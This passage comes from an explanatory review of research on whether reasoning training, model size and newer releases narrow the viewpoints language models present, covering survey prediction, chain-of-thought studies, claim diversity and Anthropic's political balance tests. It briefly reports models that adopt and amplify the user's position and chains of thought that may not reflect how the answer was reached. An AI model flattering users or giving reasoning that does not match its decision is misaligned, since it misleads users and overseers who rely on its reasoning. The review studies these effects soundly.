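R1 scored 34.52, slightly above V3, so training to reason doesn't seem to have made it a worse predictor in general. However, Hu and colleagues also tested the models on questions that different groups had answered differently. When R1 had to predict the answers of a particular group, such as religious people or people on low incomes, its score was 3.8 points lower than for the general population, while V3's was 1.3 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 4.6 points with reasoning and 3.1 without. The confidence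 intervals don't overlap in either pair. This fits the observation that R1 gives less weight than V3 to people's backgrounds, though two pairs of models are limited evidence.

Some failures probably have nothing to do with reasoning or knowledge. When predicting how many people hold conspiracy beliefs or describe themselves as manipulative, even the best models often did worse than if they had guessed that every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues think training against such views may stop models from representing the people who hold them.

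### Knowing about a disagreement without showing it

These tests require answers in percentages, so they measure a model's ability rather than its default behaviour. A model's own answers tend to concentrate on one or two options, according to earlier research cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026).

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same concentration in advice. The researchers gave 25 models situations with two possible actions and compared their recommendations with people's preferences. When people were split about evenly, many models recommended the same action almost every time.

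Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. All six could argue either side at full strength when told which one to take. When the models gave advice on public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. Models with much the same ability can therefore have very different defaults, and Pradhan and colleagues attribute these differences to training. A model might become somewhat worse, or better, at estimating percentages and still give the same advice.

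### More alternatives in the chain of thought

The argument that training to reason makes models more open to other viewpoints is based on their chains of thought, the text they write before answering. Kim and colleagues compared R1 with V3, and also compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary assistant built from the same base model. After adjusting for length, shifts of perspective were 38 percentage points more common in QwQ's chains of thought, and clashes between perspectives 29 points more common.

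The AI judge applied the label "perspective" to any move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach, so trying a second method on an algebra problem would qualify. One task, rewriting a sentence about hatred, had no single right answer. R1 proposed different wordings and objected that one added an idea missing from the original. Choosing between wordings is closer to weighing opinions than correcting a chemical formula is, but it is still a matter of style.

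Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found a similar difference in 15 small models from seven families, using only benchmarks whose questions had right answers. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models considered alternative cases or interpretations in 22–52% of responses, compared with 4–18% for ordinary models. They also expressed doubt more often, in 25–85% of responses compared with 4–28%.

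The two studies differ on whether this behaviour helps. Nyandwi and colleagues found that responses that considered alternatives were only one percentage point more likely to be correct. Models may consider alternatives more when a problem is hard, which would hide a benefit, but even among repeated attempts at the same problem, the difference was only about five points for a reasoning model. Kim and colleagues strengthened a model's internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27% to 55%. Shifts and clashes of perspective also increased. Intervening in a model gives better evidence of cause and effect than observing it, but this experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the feature may have helped in another way, such as by prompting the model to check its work.

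Kim and colleagues also tracked this behaviour during training. They took a base model with 3 billion parameters and trained it to reach a target number by combining given numbers. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%; discussing alternatives earned nothing. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to question itself and contradict its earlier ideas. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Attempts to reconcile different perspectives hardly increased, which the researchers take as a sign that the approaches competed rather than combined.

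This pattern suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. Rewards for accuracy may teach a model to treat alternatives as candidates and eliminate most of them. Such a model would raise more possibilities than an ordinary assistant but still be too confident that everyone would choose the same label. On a contested question, though, the alternatives that matter to the user are the ones the model doesn't eliminate. This explanation is conjecture, because Kim and colleagues didn't test how their trained model estimates disagreement, and Ni and colleagues didn't count the alternatives in their models' chains of thought.

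### Does the debate reach the final answer?

A direct test would count the views a model considers in its chain of thought about a contested question, then check how many appear in its answer. No published study seems to have done this, but several come close.

In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models played roles in political scenarios and were prompted to write out their thinking before each response. Most argued both sides while thinking and then settled on a compromise. Their responses often dealt more with how to communicate the position than with the decision itself. Here some of the debate seemed to appear only in the thinking, though a role that calls for a decision encourages this.

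*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that balanced answers were rare at every reasoning setting it tested. The rate ranged from 0 to 11% across topics and models, and was usually zero. The main exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where the models tended to avoid a plain yes or no. The paper suggests that developers may have given these topics special treatment. The rates would probably be higher for questions that users phrase more openly, since a yes-or-no question encourages the model to pick a side.

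*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking switched on and off. Thinking changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Without thinking, the models disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios. With thinking, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10.

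That rise might mean that thinking leads different models to the same moral view, but it could also come from how the scenarios were chosen. Models will tend to agree more on a second attempt at cases where they happened to disagree the first time, whatever changes in between. On the other 79 scenarios, the models already agreed completely, so agreement could only fall. Over all 100 scenarios, the agreement score was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. The amount of thinking also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. The study shows that light thinking rarely changes a verdict, but because the models had to give a single verdict each time, it doesn't show whether light thinking changes how many considerations an answer presents.

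Some of what a model writes while thinking may not influence its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop thinking, and that later steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with little loss of performance. An opposing view that first comes up after the model has settled would probably not affect its conclusion.

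In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on the question. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, they could read R1's final answer from its internal activity long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the thinking looked more genuine. The model backtracked or announced a realisation almost only in responses where its internal belief changed a great deal, so these moments are probably not just for show. A question about gun laws might resemble the easy case if the model has a familiar answer ready, or the difficult one if it has to work out a position.

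### Does thinking entrench a first opinion?

A person can consider objections to an opinion and end up more attached to it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests models for this, using a principle from probability theory. Someone who weighs evidence fairly can't predict which way their belief will change next, because if they could, they should have changed it already.

An AI judge read each chain of thought step by step and rated how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the equation

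change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The Martingale score, M, is 0 if a model's earlier belief doesn't predict how that belief changes, and positive if beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with those that start low. For example, if M is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.8 on one claim and 0.3 on another, the expected gap between them grows from 0.5 to 0.55 after one step.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, decisions about academic papers, and opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. With chain-of-thought reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the opinions, so entrenchment was stronger where no outcome could prove a model wrong. Telling the models to consider that they might be mistaken reduced entrenchment for forecasts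 but not for opinions.

R1 was the least entrenched of the six models. On the forum's opinions, with no special instructions, it scored 0.050, compared with 0.067 for GPT-4o, 0.116 for V3 and 0.142 for Llama 4 Scout. This is evidence against the idea that training to reason entrenches a model's first view. But the score measures entrenchment per step, and R1 usually writes much longer chains of thought. If the score stayed constant across steps, R1 would become as entrenched as V3 after about 2.2 times as many steps. R1 was also the only reasoning model in the comparison, and He and colleagues say they have not systematically studied reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

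M can also be positive when the model's opinion hasn't changed. A model may have settled on its answer at the start and only reveal it gradually, as R1 did on Boppana and colleagues' easy questions, and the judge's ratings would then climb from one step to the next. A positive score therefore shows that the text becomes more one-sided as it goes on, which might be entrenchment or just the normal way of building up to a conclusion.

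*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of what entrenchment can look like on a factual question. Asked about an award, the model gpt-oss-20b first guessed that the year was "maybe" 2005. When it reasoned for longer, it made up supporting details and became fairly sure of that date, which was wrong. The paper calls this confirmation bias. The study didn't test political opinions, though the same could plausibly happen with them.

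### Does longer thinking make answers more varied?

Switching a trained model's thinking on or off tests the effect of thinking but can't isolate the effect of the training. In Olmo 3, for example, answers to value-laden questions were almost as similar to one another with thinking off as with it on. Still, if thinking itself widened or narrowed the range of answers, users and developers could adjust that range without retraining the model.

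Studies that use models to imitate survey respondents have found different effects of reasoning on the spread of answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that when models were prompted to reason, the spread of their answers matched the human spread steadily less well, apparently because the reasoning committed a model to one justification. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning hardly changed how accurately models imitated individual respondents, but it brought the variation in their answers closer to the human level. For Gemma 4, the ratio of model variance to human variance rose from 0.83 to 0.93.

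One possible explanation is that prompting an ordinary model to reason has a different effect from reasoning that a model learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found such a difference on factual questions, but in the opposite direction. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason mainly made their answers more varied, while models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently. Any general rule would have to account for both the kind of question and the kind of reasoning.

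*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models wrote longer chains of thought about items on which people's judgements varied more, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. But the combined answers of all the models tested didn't match the range of human judgements as well as a second group of people's answers did. The length of a chain of thought may therefore be a sign that a question is contested, even when the answer doesn't show it.

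*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation*, the largest study of how reasoning affects the variety of models' output, collected over 300,000 research ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort increased the average embedding distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13–36%. AI judges detected no change in how original, feasible or clear the ideas were.

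*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-8B. It sorted ideas by the kind of research opportunity they pursued. With thinking switched on, the share of ideas pursuing "bridge" opportunities rose from 50% to 71%, and the distance from the distribution of human ideas grew from 0.38 to 0.59. The two results come from different models and use different measures. Ideas can become more varied in subject and wording while more of them follow the same template, so both results could hold for a single model. For viewpoints, the equivalent would be a set of answers that cite different facts about gun laws but all recommend the same compromise.

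More thinking is also an inefficient way to get variety. The study of three frontier models tested verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks for several answers together with their probabilities. At low reasoning effort, this method produced ideas at least as varied as the ordinary prompt did at high effort, using 80–100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea.

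## Do larger and newer models give a narrower range of views?

Comparisons of released models give mixed results. In the largest study, bigger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, but newer models mostly made a wider range than older ones. In a study of viewpoint coverage, reasoning models represented more views than similar non-reasoning models on political questions and fewer on questions about personal values. Larger models, newer models and reasoning models all tend to score better on benchmarks, so if capability itself narrowed a model's views, all three should give a narrower range.

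### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Poole-Dayan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they asked people whether a single answer represented them. Their 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each wrote about three of the 60 questions and rated all eight models' answers, shown in random order. Fifteen questions were political, and the other 45 came from PRISM and asked, for example, whether there is life after death, whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after their parents in old age.

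DeepSeek V3 had the highest OvertonScore, 0.43, meaning its answers covered an average of 43% of the viewpoints on a question. Gemma 3 had the lowest, 0.35, and was the only model that differed significantly from the average of all eight. (The paper's headline range of 0.35 to 0.41 is statistically adjusted for question difficulty.) A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.169, and every model scored at least twice that.

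Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.687. This suggests that different models cover different views. But some of the rise is probably luck, because many groups have only a few members and pooling gives each group eight chances to rate an answer highly.

Every model except V3 often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524 when viewpoints are weighted by popularity, and only V3 scored higher, at 0.530.

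Two pairs of models help to isolate the effect of training a model to reason. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3 share a base model. OpenAI released the reasoning model o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but this pair is less closely matched, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the models' sizes or whether they share a base.

| OvertonScore | R1 (reasoning) | V3 (ordinary) | o4-mini (reasoning) | GPT-4.1 (ordinary) |
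|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 questions | 0.389 | 0.433 | 0.393 | 0.388 |
| Political questions | 0.284 | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.277 |
| PRISM questions | 0.424 | 0.498 | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Political, weighted by popularity | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.540 | 0.375 |
| PRISM, weighted by popularity | 0.503 | 0.617 | 0.468 | 0.531 |

On the unweighted score, both reasoning models did better than their counterparts on political questions and worse on PRISM questions. On the weighted score, o4-mini ranked first of the eight models on the political questions and last on the PRISM questions.

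The paper tests each model only against the average of all eight, but it also gives scores for each political question, so pairs of models can be compared directly. o4-mini covered more viewpoints than GPT-4.1 on seven of these questions, fewer on one and the same number on seven. Its average lead was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.18. R1 covered more viewpoints than V3 on eight questions and fewer on three, but its average lead was only 0.04, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.14. The difference between the two OpenAI models is therefore probably real for questions of this kind, but the difference between the two DeepSeek models could easily be due to chance.

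The evidence that reasoning models do worse on PRISM questions is also limited. V3 scored significantly above the average of the eight models and o4-mini significantly below it, but neither R1 nor GPT-4.1 differed significantly from it.

The two sets of questions may give opposite results because political questions divided participants into more groups, 9.6 on average compared with 7.1, and reasoning models may be better at covering many views. The DeepSeek pair fits this explanation. R1's coverage hardly fell as the number of groups increased (a correlation of −0.05), while V3's fell more than any other model's (−0.29). The OpenAI pair doesn't fit, because o4-mini's coverage fell more than GPT-4.1's.

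Some PRISM questions also ask for advice. One participant had lent a friend £100 and wanted to know how to bring up the late repayment tactfully. People might feel represented by a sensible, friendly answer even if it contained only one suggestion, so V3's lead on this set could be partly due to its tone.

### Do newer models make fewer different claims?

Wright and colleagues compared 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics were 30 general ones, such as feminism, nuclear weapons and universal basic income, and 125 people and events associated with 12 countries. Using 200 prompts per topic, they collected 1.7 million responses containing about 70 million claims, then estimated the effective number of different claims each model made about a topic.

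That number rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's claims were more than five times as diverse as those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that models give a steadily narrower range of views as they become more capable.

GPT-5 and the Qwen 3 models were all trained to reason, but only GPT-5 showed a large gain over its predecessor, so these results don't show that training models to reason consistently produces large gains.

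The general rise depends on how one measures diversity. When Wright and colleagues measured it by the average embedding similarity between whole responses, most of the rise disappeared, and so did the differences between large and small models. GPT-5 still stood out. Embeddings can miss the difference between a claim and its negation, which is a good reason to prefer counting claims. Still, the finding for GPT-5 is more secure than the trend across families because it appears on both measures.

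Even for GPT-5, making more claims may not mean presenting more views, because the measure counts dates and names as well as positions. It also doesn't correct for the level of detail, so if GPT-5 writes more detailed answers than GPT-4o, that could explain part of its gain.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used their AI judge to estimate coverage on the political questions alone for three models from the second half of 2025. Among the eleven models, Grok 4 ranked second (0.348) and GPT-5.1 third (0.327), behind o4-mini, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked last (0.188). These estimates don't show a consistent decline among newer models. However, no people rated these three models' answers, and the judge's predictions are too uncertain to make the ranking reliable.

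### Do larger models make fewer different claims?

Larger models made a narrower range of claims, the opposite of the trend for newer models. Wright and colleagues compared small models (up to 8 billion parameters), large models (at least 27 billion) and medium-sized models in between. Using a statistical model, they estimated that small models typically made the equivalent of about 1,129 different claims per topic, medium-sized models about 910 and large models about 724, which makes the small models about one and a half times as diverse as the large ones.

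Comparing models by size is better controlled than comparing them over time, because it accounts for differences between model versions. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 came out together and had similar training. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of its models, so the evidence about size comes from the other three families.

Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so give more similar answers to different prompts about a topic. Small models may also score higher on variety because they make more mistakes. If a small model gives five different dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the measure counts five claims, but it counts only one for a large model that always gives the right date. The study didn't check whether claims were true, so its results don't show how much of the small models' extra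 variety came from mistakes.

Larger models make less varied claims than smaller ones, but newer models make more varied claims than older ones. These results conflict if size and date both stand for capability, because larger models usually know more than smaller ones from the same generation, and newer models usually know more than older ones of the same size. If greater knowledge always pushed variety in the same direction, it could explain only one of the two results.

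These findings could be consistent if size narrows a model's claims somewhat but other changes between generations widen them by more. Developers change the training data, the fine-tuning examples and the style of answers from one generation to the next. If those changes can outweigh the effect of size, a more capable model needn't be narrower. This is a guess, because the study didn't vary any of these things separately.

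#### The comparison with web search

Every model made less diverse claims than the web pages in the top 40 Google results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, reached the equivalent of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for Google. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but it was about 16% less varied; 18.7% is how much more varied Google was than GPT-5.

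The true gap may be larger, because the researchers often sampled the web less completely than they sampled the models. The comparison shows how much variety each source offers across a population of users. Few people read 40 pages or send a chatbot 200 prompts about one topic, so an individual's experience could be quite different.

Part of the gap comes from the information available to the models. When the researchers supplied passages from search results with each prompt, the average rose from about 940 claims to about 1,600. The gain was larger for topics connected with the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics connected with the other countries. One likely reason is that the researchers searched from the United States, where Google may return less varied pages about some countries.

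For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in the local language. The other three countries showed no significant difference. The prompts were in English, so this may not hold for people who ask in their own language.

### Valid answers that models leave out

A newer model can make more varied claims and still give the same short answer every time. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on questions with many valid answers. Llama 4 Scout wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times it was asked for a short article about a well-known physicist. The ten models together named only 70 physicists, while Wikipedia lists 1,077. When asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept giving Euclid's proof, although mathematicians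 have published at least 200.

The ten models are an older and a newer one from each of five developers. Kirsten and colleagues don't compare each developer's older model with its newer one, but their results make the comparison possible. They gave each model 36 prompts about six professions, using each prompt in ten separate conversations. They also held conversations in which they kept asking for a different person until they had ten answers.

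| Older → newer model | Different names per prompt, by default | Different names over all prompts, when asked for alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 2.5 → 2.2 | 115 → 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5 → 1.9 | 148 → 151 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 → 2.0 | 139 → 113 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B → Qwen 3 4B | 4.0 → 2.8 | 134 → 159 |
| Mistral 7B → Ministral 3 8B | 2.9 → 3.2 | 123 → 156 |

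The newer model named fewer people by default in four of the five pairs, though the confidence intervals are clearly separate only for Gemini and Llama. When asked for alternatives, the newer model named more people in four of the five pairs. So newer models may be able to give more answers but offer fewer unless asked.

Of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash gave the narrowest range of answers by default. But when asked 100 times for someone not already named, it gave an average of 88 valid names, more than any other model. Qwen 2.5 had the widest default range but gave only 26 valid names. Most of its answers in that test were invalid, such as naming Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

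This can be consistent with the finding that newer models make more diverse claims, because the two studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues counted everything a model said in response to 200 different prompts, while Kirsten and colleagues counted only whom it chose to write about. A model that always chose Einstein but told a new story about him each time would score as much more diverse in Wright and colleagues' study.

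Choosing a physicist also differs from discussing gun laws, because Einstein is an uncontroversial example and naming him doesn't deny that other physicists exist. If models treat opinions the same way, users will often hear the most familiar position first and have to ask for the others. The experiment doesn't test this, but it shows how much the conclusion can depend on whether one measures what models say by default or what they can say when asked.

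### Do different models make the same argument?

Models from different developers may also converge on the same view. In Kirsten and colleagues' study, they agreed far more on public debates than on one of the mathematics problems, which was to prove Fermat's little theorem. The GPT models usually proved it from Euler's theorem, while the Gemini models usually used induction.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays with essays by five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. An AI judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which were substantially the same. In 195 *New York Times* debates, each with several invited contributors, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. For longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

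The study's design makes the gap look wider than it would be between ordinary people and ordinary model answers. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the study counted only its most typical argument and left out any rarer ones. Editors had invited the human writers to debate, presumably because they would say different things. A random group of readers would probably have repeated one another more often.

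Training on the old debates doesn't seem to explain the models' agreement. In six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some too recent to be in the training data, 84% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 36% of the models'.

#### Agreement is not one-sidedness

These figures don't measure viewpoint coverage. For example, in a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility, a position that partly agrees with both sides. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models began their main argument with "While" and weighed better public services against a threat to democratic accountability.

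Models that agree with each other can still cover either a wide or a narrow range of views in each answer. If five models all set out both sides fairly, none of their arguments would be unique, but a reader of any one answer would see both sides. Every argument would be unique if each model instead defended a different extreme position, but a reader of one answer would see only that position.

Agreement between models still has a drawback, because someone who consults a second or third model learns little that is new. A compromise can also leave views out. Only two of the nine human writers on cleanliness made an argument like the models'. One of the others argued that hygiene standards differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings. Another argued that social factors in the 19th century started the obsession with cleanliness and that advertising sustains it by exploiting social anxieties.

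Models repeated one another's supporting points too. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The human writers tended to cite a particular case, such as the lack of flood protection before Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often cited a general principle or what "research indicates".

As with the physicists, the models gave a wider range of arguments when asked to. When the researchers requested a varied set of essays, each model produced 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together produced 74%. Together they produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those made by a single writer, which may be eccentric but may also include the ones most worth hearing.

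#### Is capability the cause?

*Argument Collapse* can't show whether models have become more alike as they have improved, because it includes no older or smaller models. It also doesn't compare models with and without reasoning, since all five had reasoning switched on. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning effort, but only with the prompt that asked for varied essays, so that test can't show whether more reasoning narrows the arguments the model makes by default.

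The study does offer some evidence that the agreement has a different cause, preference tuning. Kim, Chang and colleagues gave pairs of essays to two reward models, which learn from human preferences and score answers during preference tuning. When both essays were by people, one reward model favoured the essay with the more common argument in 75% of debates, and the other did so in 67%. Developers who tune a model towards such scores would push it towards common arguments, whether or not they also trained it on questions with right answers, such as mathematics. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the five developers may use quite different reward models.

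### Too many differences at once

Meta's models show why it is hard to attribute any of these results to capability. Llama 4 Maverick is newer than Llama 3.3, but it had lower coverage on both the political and the PRISM questions, by 0.02 to 0.08 depending on the question set and the weighting. Meta also tried to make Llama 4 more politically balanced, and says that it takes a strong political position half as often as Llama 3.3. A model that avoids taking sides may satisfy fewer of the people who have taken one. The two models also had different training data, and neither differed significantly from the average of the eight models, so the drop may have been chance.

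Even R1 and V3, which share a base model, were tuned differently, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't hold answer length fixed. With only eight models from five developers, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of size, date, reasoning, tuning and length.

The comparison of sizes within a model version avoids some of these problems, so it is the strongest evidence here that something associated with capability narrows a model's output. But it measured the variety of claims across many prompts, and some of those claims were probably false. None of these studies made the equivalent comparison for viewpoint coverage, by asking people whether the small and large versions of one model represented their views.

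## How much of a released model's balance comes from separate training?

No developer appears to have published an estimate of how much of a model's balance comes from separate training, but the share could be large. Anthropic trains its Claude models to discuss politics fairly and also instructs them to do so at the start of every conversation on its website. Recent Claude models acknowledge opposing views more often than earlier ones, even though they are better at mathematics and programming. This could be because capability training doesn't narrow a model's views, or because the separate training more than makes up for it.

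### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists what the company wants from Claude on political topics. Claude should be accurate on every topic, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would accept. These rules suggest that balance is inappropriate on a settled question, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The rules are defaults for Anthropic's own products, and businesses that build on Claude can choose different values.

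OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Most of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rules, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the spec also forbids steering users by emphasising some perspectives and omitting others. On climate policy, for example, a model should give both economic and environmental arguments.

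The two companies therefore ask for much the same thing on disputed questions. But a model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI released o4-mini two months after that version of the spec, and the model's answer about carbon emissions still represented only one of three camps.

Anthropic also says it trains for balance through what it calls character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards responses that come closer to a set of written traits. Since early 2024, these traits have included explaining different perspectives with nuance instead of defending only liberal or only conservative positions, and discussing subjects like abortion and gun control without taking sides. Because balanced answers are rewarded here, reinforcement learning can teach a model to present several views in politics, even if it might also teach the model to settle on one answer in mathematics.

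Anthropic says in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) that, after the base model stage, it trained the models toward the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. It also reports improvements in coding and in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Any difference between these models and an earlier Claude model therefore reflects the combined effects of character training and capability training.

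### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests political balance by making the same request from opposite sides. For example, it asks a model why some people believe that Republican approaches to healthcare are superior, and asks the same about Democratic approaches. The automated test it released in November 2025 has 1,350 such pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and questions about the model's opinion.

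An AI grader, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores the responses in three ways. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. The opposing-perspectives score is the share of responses that acknowledge the other side through qualifications, caveats or uncertainty. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.

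The results below come from Anthropic's original report, except for some of the competitors' figures, which come from its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 19% | 3% |
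| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini was the most even-handed of the six but seldom acknowledged the other side. This is possible because the even-handedness score compares the two responses with each other. A model that enthusiastically agreed with every user could score 100% without ever presenting an opposing argument.

The opposing-perspectives score comes closer to measuring viewpoint coverage, but a higher score isn't always better. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats, and Anthropic instructs Claude to make the best case for a view when asked.

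The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with the claude.ai system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), Grok and Llama with their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini with none. Claude's prompt encourages it to offer alternative perspectives where appropriate, and Anthropic takes Opus 4.5's good results as a sign that this prompt works. Some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore come from a few sentences in Claude's prompt rather than from training.

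### The opposing-perspectives score over time

The published results suggest that Claude acknowledges the other side much more often than it did a year ago.

| Model | Results published | Opposing perspectives, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 35% (28% before a correction) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
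| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 75.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Higher than other recent Claude models |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Part of the rise happened between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, since Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as substantially more likely to acknowledge opposing perspectives. The rise may not have been steady, because in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity overall.

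The 46% and 75.8% scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic warns in its 2026 cards that "routine evaluation updates" have changed older models' scores, but doesn't say how. It also revises the system prompt regularly, so an older and a newer model may have had different instructions. Scores from before November 2025 can't be added to the series, because Anthropic's earlier assessments, which began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, used a manual version of the test. Anthropic also corrected Sonnet 4.5's score by seven percentage points 11 days after publishing it.

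The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the most reliable because both figures come from the same card. The figure rose by about 16 points, but this comparison applies to claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be balanced.

Anthropic also publishes results without the system prompt. In these, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, a difference of about 46 pairs out of 1,350. It refused in 2.1% of cases, down from 5.1%. Anthropic says the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Treating such requests alike is fairer, but it doesn't mean that either response in a pair mentions more views.

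Even-handedness scores have little room left to rise. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, and in October 2026 the company reported even-handedness scores of 99% for all three of its 5.5 models.

### What if capability training did narrow views?

From one model to the next, developers change the character training, the system prompt and the test as well as the amount of capability training, and all of these changes affect the published opposing-perspectives score. Capability training could therefore narrow a model's views without the score falling.

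Anthropic reported that Opus 5's score rose by 16 points. That rise is consistent with capability training having no effect and the other changes adding all 16 points, but also with capability training lowering the score by 20 points and the other changes raising it by 36.

Companies also had political reasons to work on balance while capabilities were improving. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its political neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". If companies responded to that pressure by training harder for balance, balance scores would have risen alongside capability without capability causing the rise.

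Capability training might even raise the score directly. The claude.ai prompt asks for other perspectives, so a model that follows instructions more reliably should provide them more often. Part of Opus 5's gain could come from following that instruction more reliably, which would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody asks for balance. Removing the system prompt avoids this problem but doesn't remove the effect of character training, which is already in the model's parameters.

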